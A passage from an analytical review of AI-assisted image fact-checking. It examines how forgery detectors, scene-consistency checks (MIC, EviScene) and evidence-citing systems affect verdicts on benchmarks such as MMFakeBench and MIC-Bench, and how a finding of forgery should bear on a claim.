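Sagar and colleagues report no error bars, repeated runs or significance tests, so it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to chance. Systems that search the web can vary a lot. *D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) reports a spread of ±14.6 percentage points for DEFAME's accuracy on a sample of DGM4 and ±9.2 points on VERITE. The changes of 0.07 and 0.04 that Sagar and colleagues found are smaller than either spread, although both are falls.

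There is also a problem with the detectors' figures on MMFakeBench. FatFormer has an accuracy of 0.79 and a recall of 0.53. If that is the average recall for real and fake pairs, as is usual on this benchmark, the two recalls add up to 1.06. With 70% fake pairs, its accuracy could be at most:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.72

Most of the detectors' figures would fit a set split about 80/20, while those for the two versions of the fact checker fit a split closer to 60/40. The detectors may have been scored on different labels or items, so comparing them with the fact checkers is risky. Comparing the two versions of the fact checker with each other is less risky, because their figures could come from the same set.

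Giving a language model an unexplained "real" or "fake" label and an uncalibrated score can make its verdicts worse. Researchers could investigate why by giving the same system the correct label for each picture instead of the detector's guess. If the verdicts improved, the main problem would be the detector's mistakes; otherwise, it would be how the system uses the information.

### Systems that gained from checking the image

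*MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) found a gain on the same benchmark, MMFakeBench. Its system uses GPT-4o mini to check whether the image looks generated or manipulated, whether it matches the headline, and whether web searches support the headline. The system labels an image-headline pair authentic only if it passes all three checks. The table shows the effect of removing the first check on the benchmark's 1,000 validation items.

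| Measure | With the image check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for misinformation | 0.817 | 0.765 |
| True text with a false picture: share caught | 92% | 56% |
| False text: share caught | 84.3% | 80.7% |
| Mismatched picture and text: share caught | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Real pairs wrongly flagged | 34.3% | 37.0% |

The image check caught 52 more fake pairs. The gain was largest among the 100 items with true text and a false picture, which accounted for 36 of the 52. The gain did not come from flagging more real pairs as fake.

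MERIT checks images by asking the language model to look for things like warped hands, inconsistent lighting and impossible scenes, rather than by using a pixel detector. This suits MMFakeBench because some of its pictures contain impossible details invented by ChatGPT, such as angels welcoming people on a snowy mountain. A fake news photograph of an ordinary street would be much harder to catch this way. MERIT also treats any pair with a generated picture as misinformation, which is always right on this benchmark but would be wrong for a true report illustrated with an AI image.

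The nearly identical F1 scores of MERIT and Sagar's system are not comparable because MERIT's score covers only the misinformation class. MERIT's F1 averaged over both classes would be about 0.71.

Amarasinghe and colleagues combined DEFAME with HAMMER, a detector trained on DGM4 that examines the picture and caption together and marks the parts that may be altered. They tried combining the results with fixed rules, and also tried giving everything to a language model. The table shows accuracy, counting "not enough information" as correct.

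| Test set | DEFAME alone | HAMMER alone | Combined by rules | Combined by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM4 | 64.1% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| DGM4+ (fabricated scenes) | 78.2% | 18.1% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| VERITE (misleading captions) | 62.7% | 41.8% | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | 79.2% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 78.1% |

The large gain on DGM4 is less impressive than it looks, because HAMMER had trained on this kind of forgery and eight of the nine equal groups in the sample were manipulated. A program that flagged everything would be 88.9% accurate. Adding the detector did not help on Fakeddit. The results on VERITE are mixed, and the smaller differences could be due to chance, given the spreads Amarasinghe and colleagues report.

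Training a detector on examples from one benchmark can greatly improve its score there but lower its score on another. When Liu and colleagues trained HAMMER on 1,000 MMFakeBench examples, its score on that benchmark rose from 44.1 to 72.4, but its score on DGM4 fell from 83.2 to 63.2. A newsroom that retrains its detector for the latest fakes should therefore test it again on older ones.

The rules in D-SECURE are more useful than its scores. If DEFAME finds support for a post and HAMMER finds an edit, the system labels the post "locally manipulated but globally supported". If DEFAME can't find enough evidence, the system labels it "manipulated but unverifiable". These labels separate authenticity from veracity, but Amarasinghe and colleagues counted both labels as "refuted" when they calculated the scores, which removes that distinction.

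### Turning a detector's output into text

*MAFT* (Kakizaki, Matsunaga and Furukawa, 2025) describes a system that converts all its evidence to text. The system describes pictures in words, transcribes speech, extracts the claims and searches the web for evidence. It also runs a deepfake detector and passes the result on as text. A language model then writes a report from all of this.

One example is a post with a graph showing almost 8 billion COVID-19 infections by 2024. According to I2SC's *When Images Lie*, a blog post about MAFT, the system found that the real figure was about 704 million. This verdict would be the same whether a person or an AI model drew the graph.

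Converting the detector's result to text lets a language model weigh it alongside the search results, but a statement like "The image is real, with a probability of 1.000" sounds like support for the whole post. It is clearer to say "The detector found no sign of a face swap, and it did not test the caption", which shows that the caption still needs to be checked.

Systems also differ in when they use a detector. *T^2Agent* (2025), which inspired the search method in the Sagar experiment, has a set of tools that includes forgery detection, web search and consistency checks. AgentFact always runs its detector, DIRE. Xu and colleagues removed DIRE only together with reverse image search, so their test doesn't show whether DIRE helped.

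### From a finding of forgery to a verdict

What the post claims determines how a finding of forgery should change the verdict. A post often makes several claims, so the fact checker has to separate them first.

| What the post claims | The detector finds forgery | The detector finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is an unaltered photograph | Refuted, if the finding is reliable | Not settled. Look for the original or other footage. |
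| An event happened | The picture no longer counts as evidence. Check the event in other ways. | The picture may be evidence, once the checker has confirmed what, where and when it shows. |
| A fact that the picture only illustrates | No change | No change |

The Sturgeon post shows how one picture can need two verdicts. If the claim is "this is an unaltered photograph of Nicola Sturgeon answering questions", the face swap is enough to refute it, because no news report about the session could make the photograph genuine.

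If the claim is that Sturgeon answered questions from opposition leaders, the face swap only means that the photograph can't be used as evidence. The report that Sagar and colleagues' system found still supports the claim, so the checker should label the event "supported" and the picture "altered". If the caption had given a date, the checker would also need evidence for that session.

Probability shows why forgery doesn't automatically refute the event. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Once a picture turns out to be forged:

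odds of the event = odds without the picture × (chance of such a fake if the event happened ÷ chance of such a fake if it did not)

Suppose a checker gives a rumour a 20% chance of being true before seeing any picture. A convincing photograph raises this to 80%, but then proves to be fake. If people are equally likely to fake such a picture whether or not the event happened, the chance returns to 20%. If they are three times as likely to fake one for an invented event, the chance falls to about 8%. The chance could also end up above 20%, because major news often leads people to make fake pictures of real events. These figures are illustrative, and a checker will rarely know the real ratio, so it is usually better to look for other evidence than to guess.

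Sometimes the detector finds no forgery because the footage is real and only the caption is false. Sagar and colleagues mention a video of a doctor collapsing that people shared as showing an effect of a COVID-19 vaccine. The video dates from early 2020, months before the vaccination campaigns began. A system that treated "no forgery" as support for the caption would be less likely to look for the date, which refutes the caption.

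The giraffe picture illustrates the last row of the table. Its caption says people can now interpret the humming sounds giraffes use to communicate. The system correctly labelled the pair fake, but it gave the manipulated picture as one of the reasons. No photograph of a giraffe, real or fake, could show whether people understand its humming. The searches confirmed only that giraffes hum at night, so the system should have called the claim unsupported and reported the manipulation separately.

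Sagar and colleagues' system conflicts with this table because it never labels a pair real if either the text or the picture is classified as fake with high confidence. That rule is correct for MMFakeBench's labels, but in a published fact check it would label a true report false if its picture were fake.

### What the detector has to report

An automated fact checker can't apply these rules if the detector outputs only "fake" and a percentage. The output must include what was altered, how strong the evidence is, and whether the detector works on this kind of file.

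The altered region determines which claim is affected. If someone replaced Sturgeon's face, the picture can't show that she was there. If the edit only removed a microphone from the corner, her face may still be genuine, though the checker should look for the original because there could be other edits. A detector that only scores the whole picture can't distinguish these cases. If the entire image appears to be AI-generated, the detector should report that instead of marking a region.

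The most useful figures for deciding how much confidence to place in a detector's result are how often it gives that result for forged pictures and how often for genuine ones. Suppose a detector flags 60% of face swaps and 3% of unaltered news photographs. A flag is then 20 times as likely for a face swap as for an unaltered photograph. If there is no flag, the odds of a face swap fall only to about 41% of what they were (0.40 ÷ 0.97). The same detector can therefore give strong evidence of forgery and weak evidence of authenticity, a difference that a single score such as 1.000 does not show. The probability of forgery after a flag also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures being checked.

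Those rates apply only under the conditions in which someone measured them. The detector should report which kinds of edit and which generators its tests covered, and how small or compressed the pictures were. If a file falls outside those conditions, the right output is "cannot assess", and the fact checker should treat authenticity as unknown. A usable report on the Sturgeon picture might read:

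> The face of the woman speaking has probably been swapped. In tests on news photographs of similar size and compression, the tool flagged 60% of face swaps and 3% of unaltered pictures. These tests did not include screenshots. This result does not show whether the event in the caption happened.

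## Checking whether the pictured scene fits the known facts

Sagar and colleagues' fact checker gave worse verdicts when it included a forgery detector. Another approach is to check whether the scene fits what is known about the place, the date and the people, regardless of how the picture was made. In March 2026 an X user posted a picture that supposedly showed Muslims blocking a highway in Abuja, Nigeria, to pray. The Nigerian fact-checking site Dubawa examined it in *Photo of Muslims worshipping on Abuja road, AI-generated* (2026). The traffic in the picture was on the left, but Nigerians drive on the right. The surroundings also didn't resemble any place the checkers knew in Abuja. They then ran the picture through two AI detectors, and both gave it a 98% score for AI generation.

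Readers can look up which side Nigerians drive on, but they can't check how a detector arrived at 98%. The traffic clue, however, is evidence only about the picture. Dubawa concluded that because the picture was AI-generated, the claim that Muslims had prayed on the highway was false. Its article gives no other evidence about whether anyone prayed there, so "unsupported" would have been a better verdict.

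Checkers found similar errors in a fake video of Muslims praying on the London Underground, described in Full Fact's *Video of Muslims praying in Tube carriage is fake*. PolitiFact (2026) and EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* found others in AI images about Nicolás Maduro's capture. Each clue could also have an innocent explanation:

| What the picture shows | What it conflicts with | Innocent explanation to rule out |
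|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the left in Abuja | Nigerians drive on the right | Someone mirrored a real photo, or roadworks moved the traffic |
| Red and yellow poles in one Tube carriage | Full Fact found no Tube train with both | A repair, or a train the checkers didn't know about |
| A Venezuelan flag with the wrong number of stars | The current flag has eight | Some government opponents still use the old seven-star flag |
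| Uniform patches that match no military unit | Real units have known insignia | Blur has made a real badge unreadable |

### How MIC learns to find a wrong detail

In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find details that conflict with a caption and explain the conflict. Their nine types of detail, based on van Ess's guide for GIJN, are clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and environment.

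Their dataset, MIC-Bench, contains 4,406 captions from New York Times photographs. Each caption comes with the real photo and a copy in which an OpenAI image model, GPT-Image-1.5, changed one detail. In a New York street scene from 1951, for example, a pizza sign became a poster for the 2014 World Cup. In another edited picture, Nigeria's president wears Ghanaian ceremonial cloth to vote in his home town. Two people reviewed each candidate for the test set, and the team kept only those both approved.

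MIC starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and has two training stages. In the first, the model learns from worked examples to write its reasoning, a verdict, the type of error, a description of the wrong detail and an explanation of the conflict. In the second, it writes eight answers for each picture, and software scores them:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.35 × verdict + 0.25 × type + 0.15 × description + 0.15 × explanation

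The format, verdict and type each score 1 or 0. The description and explanation score higher the closer they are in meaning to reference texts. For a genuine photo, only the format and verdict count. Training then makes an answer more likely if it beats the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) ÷ (their standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Suppose the wrong detail is a flag. An answer that identifies the flag and scores 0.9 for its description and 0.8 for its explanation gets a reward of 0.955. An answer that correctly rejects the picture but blames a shop sign, and scores 0.2 for each, still gets 0.51. The reward favours good reasons but also gives some credit for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason.

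Zeng and colleagues tested the model in two settings. In the first, the inserted details, such as a particular country's flag, had appeared in other photos during training. In the second, the details were new to the model. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent pictures.

| System | Macro-F1, familiar details | Macro-F1, new details | Error type identified, familiar / new |
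|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.399 | 0.407 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.539 | 0.530 | 12% / 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 0.589 | 0.594 | 19% / 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.640 | 0.631 | 32% / 34% |
| MIC after the first stage | 0.902 | 0.862 | 87% / 75% |
| MIC after both stages | 0.949 | 0.903 | 90% / 79% |

The 11 comparison systems scored between 0.39 and 0.64. They had no training on these examples, so training on this exact task explains much of the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first stage.

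GPT-5.4-mini tended to accept the altered pictures, possibly because models often report what they expect instead of what an image shows. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a test with 300 pairs of ordinary and odd images, gives the examples of reporting six fingers as five or a blue banana as yellow. A model that mistakes a foreign flag for the expected one in this way will not notice that the flag is wrong. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built another test from counter-intuitive pictures because models can do well on ordinary ones by relying on expectations.

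### Whether MIC only recognises AI editing

Every inconsistent picture in MIC-Bench comes from the AI image model GPT-Image-1.5, and every consistent one is an ordinary photograph. A program that recognised the model's traces could therefore get every verdict right without reading a caption.

MIC did worse when Zeng and colleagues removed the captions, which suggests that it uses them. They also remade the edits with FLUX.2-klein, a generator not used in MIC's training. MIC still beat the other models but did noticeably worse than before, and the team acknowledge that it may have partly adapted to its training generator. This test can't rule out the shortcut, because all the AI images were still inconsistent and the two generators may leave some of the same traces.

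In a better control, Zeng and colleagues used the AI image generator FLUX to make both versions. For each of 200 captions, it made one picture with a wrong detail and another with a harmless addition, such as a pickup truck in Texas or a food cart in Bangkok. A model that rejected every AI image would have a macro-F1 of 0.33. CLIP scored 0.345 and MIC 0.849.

MIC's F1 scores for the two classes imply that it caught 184 of the 200 inconsistent pictures and wrongly flagged 44 (22%) of the 200 consistent ones. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the genuine photographs. MIC therefore compares the scene with the caption, but AI traces probably also make it more likely to reject a picture. Alternatively, FLUX may have accidentally introduced other errors into the consistent pictures.

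Other tests examined how well the skill transfers:

- When the team left flags and signs out of training, MIC had a macro-F1 of 0.839 on those two types but named the right type only 46% of the time.
- On 100 pictures from another dataset, MiRAGeNews, MIC classified 95 correctly and GPT-5.4-mini classified 93. The fakes had errors such as foreign police uniforms and wrong national flags, so a general-purpose model can find some errors of this kind without special training.
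- On pictures from 25 news events in 2026, MIC still did best, but its lead in identifying and explaining the errors was smaller. It can't look anything up, so it depends on what the model already knows.

Zeng and colleagues also examined 30 of MIC's failures. In 15, MIC missed the altered detail, such as a Filipino shirt on the candidate at a Trump rally near Las Vegas. In nine others, it attributed something to the wrong country or brand, and in five it described something that was not in the picture. For a protest scene in Ramallah, MIC correctly found an inconsistency but attributed it to a Dell shop sign that did not exist, when the edit had replaced Arabic signs with Urdu ones.

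### EviScene's investigations

EviScene, the system by Wang and colleagues, can search for facts the model lacks. Unlike the systems tested on AVerImaTeC, it receives no written claim, so it has to work out what the picture conveys before checking whether that is true.

Its dataset, EviLens, has 10,174 images from five sources:

| Source | Correct label | Images |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures of documented situations | Supported | 2,073 |
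| Web images that other sources confirm | Supported | 1,041 |
| AI pictures that change a fact in a documented situation | Refuted | 3,106 |
| AI pictures of invented events involving real people or organisations | Refuted | 3,067 |
| Images that fact checkers have debunked | Refuted | 887 |

MIC-Bench includes AI pictures of documented situations, which make it much less useful to judge an image by whether it was AI-generated. On the test set of 1,527 images, a program that rejected every picture generated for the benchmark and accepted every web image would have a balanced accuracy of only about 63%.

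EviScene investigates one step at a time:

1. The model notes what the latest result established, what is still open and what to do next.
2. It uses one tool. It can enlarge part of the picture, read text in it, search the web, run a reverse image search, open a page or compare the picture with another one.
3. The software adds the result to the history, and the model uses it to choose the next step. An investigation can have up to 24 actions.
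4. The model writes a verdict and an explanation that cites the results it used.

The history matters because a search can find the right subject but the wrong event. One test picture involved a museum, and a page about the museum would not be enough unless it helped distinguish the opening from an earlier stage of construction.

The instructions also tell the model not to call a picture false solely because it has distorted fingers or is suspected of being AI-generated. The model must find a factual contradiction, and a search that finds nothing does not prove one. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites.

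Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,872 investigations by a much larger model. They then looked for the step where one of the small model's own investigations went wrong and had a frozen copy of the small model try again with a hint. If the new investigation succeeded, they trained the small model to make the better decision without the hint.

### Right verdicts without evidence

Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy and the share of all test images for which a system gave the right verdict and sufficient evidence. The table compares models using only the picture with the same models using EviScene's tools.

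| System | Balanced accuracy | Right verdict with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture only | 75.87% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5 with EviScene | 78.13% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, picture only | 75.64% | 9.10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EviScene | 81.57% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, picture only | 65.70% | 1.70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with EviScene, before training | 72.34% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with EviScene, after training | 79.05% | 52.26% |

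Judging from the picture alone, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on about 1,130 of the 1,527 images. It gave sufficient evidence for only 56, which is unsurprising because it could not search. But its balanced accuracy was only about two points lower than with the tools, so someone who saw only that figure could think the investigation hardly mattered.

GPT-5.5 was wrong about nearly 400 images, and a bare verdict doesn't show a fact checker which ones. The checker would have to investigate every picture again and would have nothing to show readers in the meantime. If the system cites a page as evidence, the checker can open it and see whether it settles the question.

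The trained Qwen model gave sufficient evidence for only about two thirds of its correct verdicts. It rejected about 20% of the supported pictures, down from nearly half before training, and accepted 22% of the refuted ones.

When Wang and colleagues turned off web search, the trained model's balanced accuracy fell by less than five points, to 74.37%. Its evidence score, which a test of verdicts alone would not have measured, fell by more than 16 points, to 35.89%.

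These evidence scores depend on another AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which compared each explanation with private reference material. It had helped train the Qwen system and was one of the models tested, so its judgements may not be entirely neutral.

### Forgeries with no factual error

Looking for factual errors can expose a fake only if the fake contains one. Zeng and colleagues put an error in every fake, and Wang and colleagues did so in most of theirs, so neither set of scores measures how often real forgeries contain errors.

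Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, examined 218 of the pictures that people had found harder to classify. Only 12 showed something socially or culturally implausible. The pictures came from 2024 generators, and most were not about particular news events. The share could be higher for news fakes, because a fake about a known event can contradict more known facts.

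A careful forger can avoid many errors by starting with a real photo. For example, checking uniforms, places or seasons would not reveal the tears that the White House added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face. A forger can also use the fact checker's checklist to correct errors, such as a wrong flag, before posting the picture.

Checkers can partly answer this objection by investigating the event as well as the details. If a fake shows two ministers shaking hands, with the right flags and furniture, travel records could still show that one of them was in another country that day. Such checks are harder for private meetings or for events that happened an hour ago. If a system finds no contradiction, the checker should report only that the system found none.

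### Real scenes that look wrong

Pustina (2026), in *This viral image of President Maduro’s arrest is AI-generated*, treated the letters DEA on a vest as a clue that the picture was fake, because the Drug Enforcement Administration had not carried out the capture. The picture was fake, but the letters were weak evidence. Donald Trump later posted a photo of Maduro in custody, which EBU Spotlight noted also appears to show a DEA agent beside him. In that photo, Maduro is wearing a grey Nike tracksuit, eye shields and ear defenders, which many people might have taken for an AI generator's mistake.

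A clue's value also depends on when it is checked. Full Fact counted the military fatigues as evidence against the fake arrival picture, but they would have proved nothing two days later, when real images showed Maduro next to people in military gear.

People often reject genuine photos even without a misleading clue. Participants in the study by Kamali and colleagues recognised real photographs as real 74% of the time on average, but recognised the hardest one only 28% of the time. The researchers' examples of implausible scenes include two Japanese businessmen hugging, which may be unusual but does happen.

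MIC-Bench has the same problem. It labels both a 2014 poster in a 1951 photograph and soldiers in Burkina Faso carrying Italian rifles as "inconsistencies", although only the poster is impossible. A model trained to treat both as errors may learn to reject anything unfamiliar. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is greatest for places and cultures that appear rarely in the model's training data, and they recommend that a person review MIC's output.

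Software could help by reporting whether a detail is impossible or only unexpected for the claimed place or date. If a detail is impossible, the checker can rule out that place or date after confirming the fact that makes it impossible. An unexpected detail is a reason to ask someone who knows the area or look for another photo of the same event.

### Generated pictures of true events

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an AI-generated picture of Maduro in US custody could count as "supported", although EBU Spotlight rated a set of such pictures "false". A reader who sees "supported" beside a picture may think it is a real photograph.

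A forged picture can mislead people even when the main event is true. For example, an AI picture of a real arrest might show the prisoner with a bruised face. Reports of the arrest support the general scene, but someone could use the picture as evidence of a beating that never happened. A system may accept the picture if it checks only whether the arrest took place and not whether the prisoner was bruised.

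Wang and colleagues had experts check the people, activities and context in their generated pictures against records of the events. This makes the dataset's labels more reliable, but records seldom confirm every injury, gesture or facial expression. In the hypothetical arrest example, a fact checker's caption could read: "The arrest is confirmed. This image is AI-generated and is not evidence of the prisoner's injuries."
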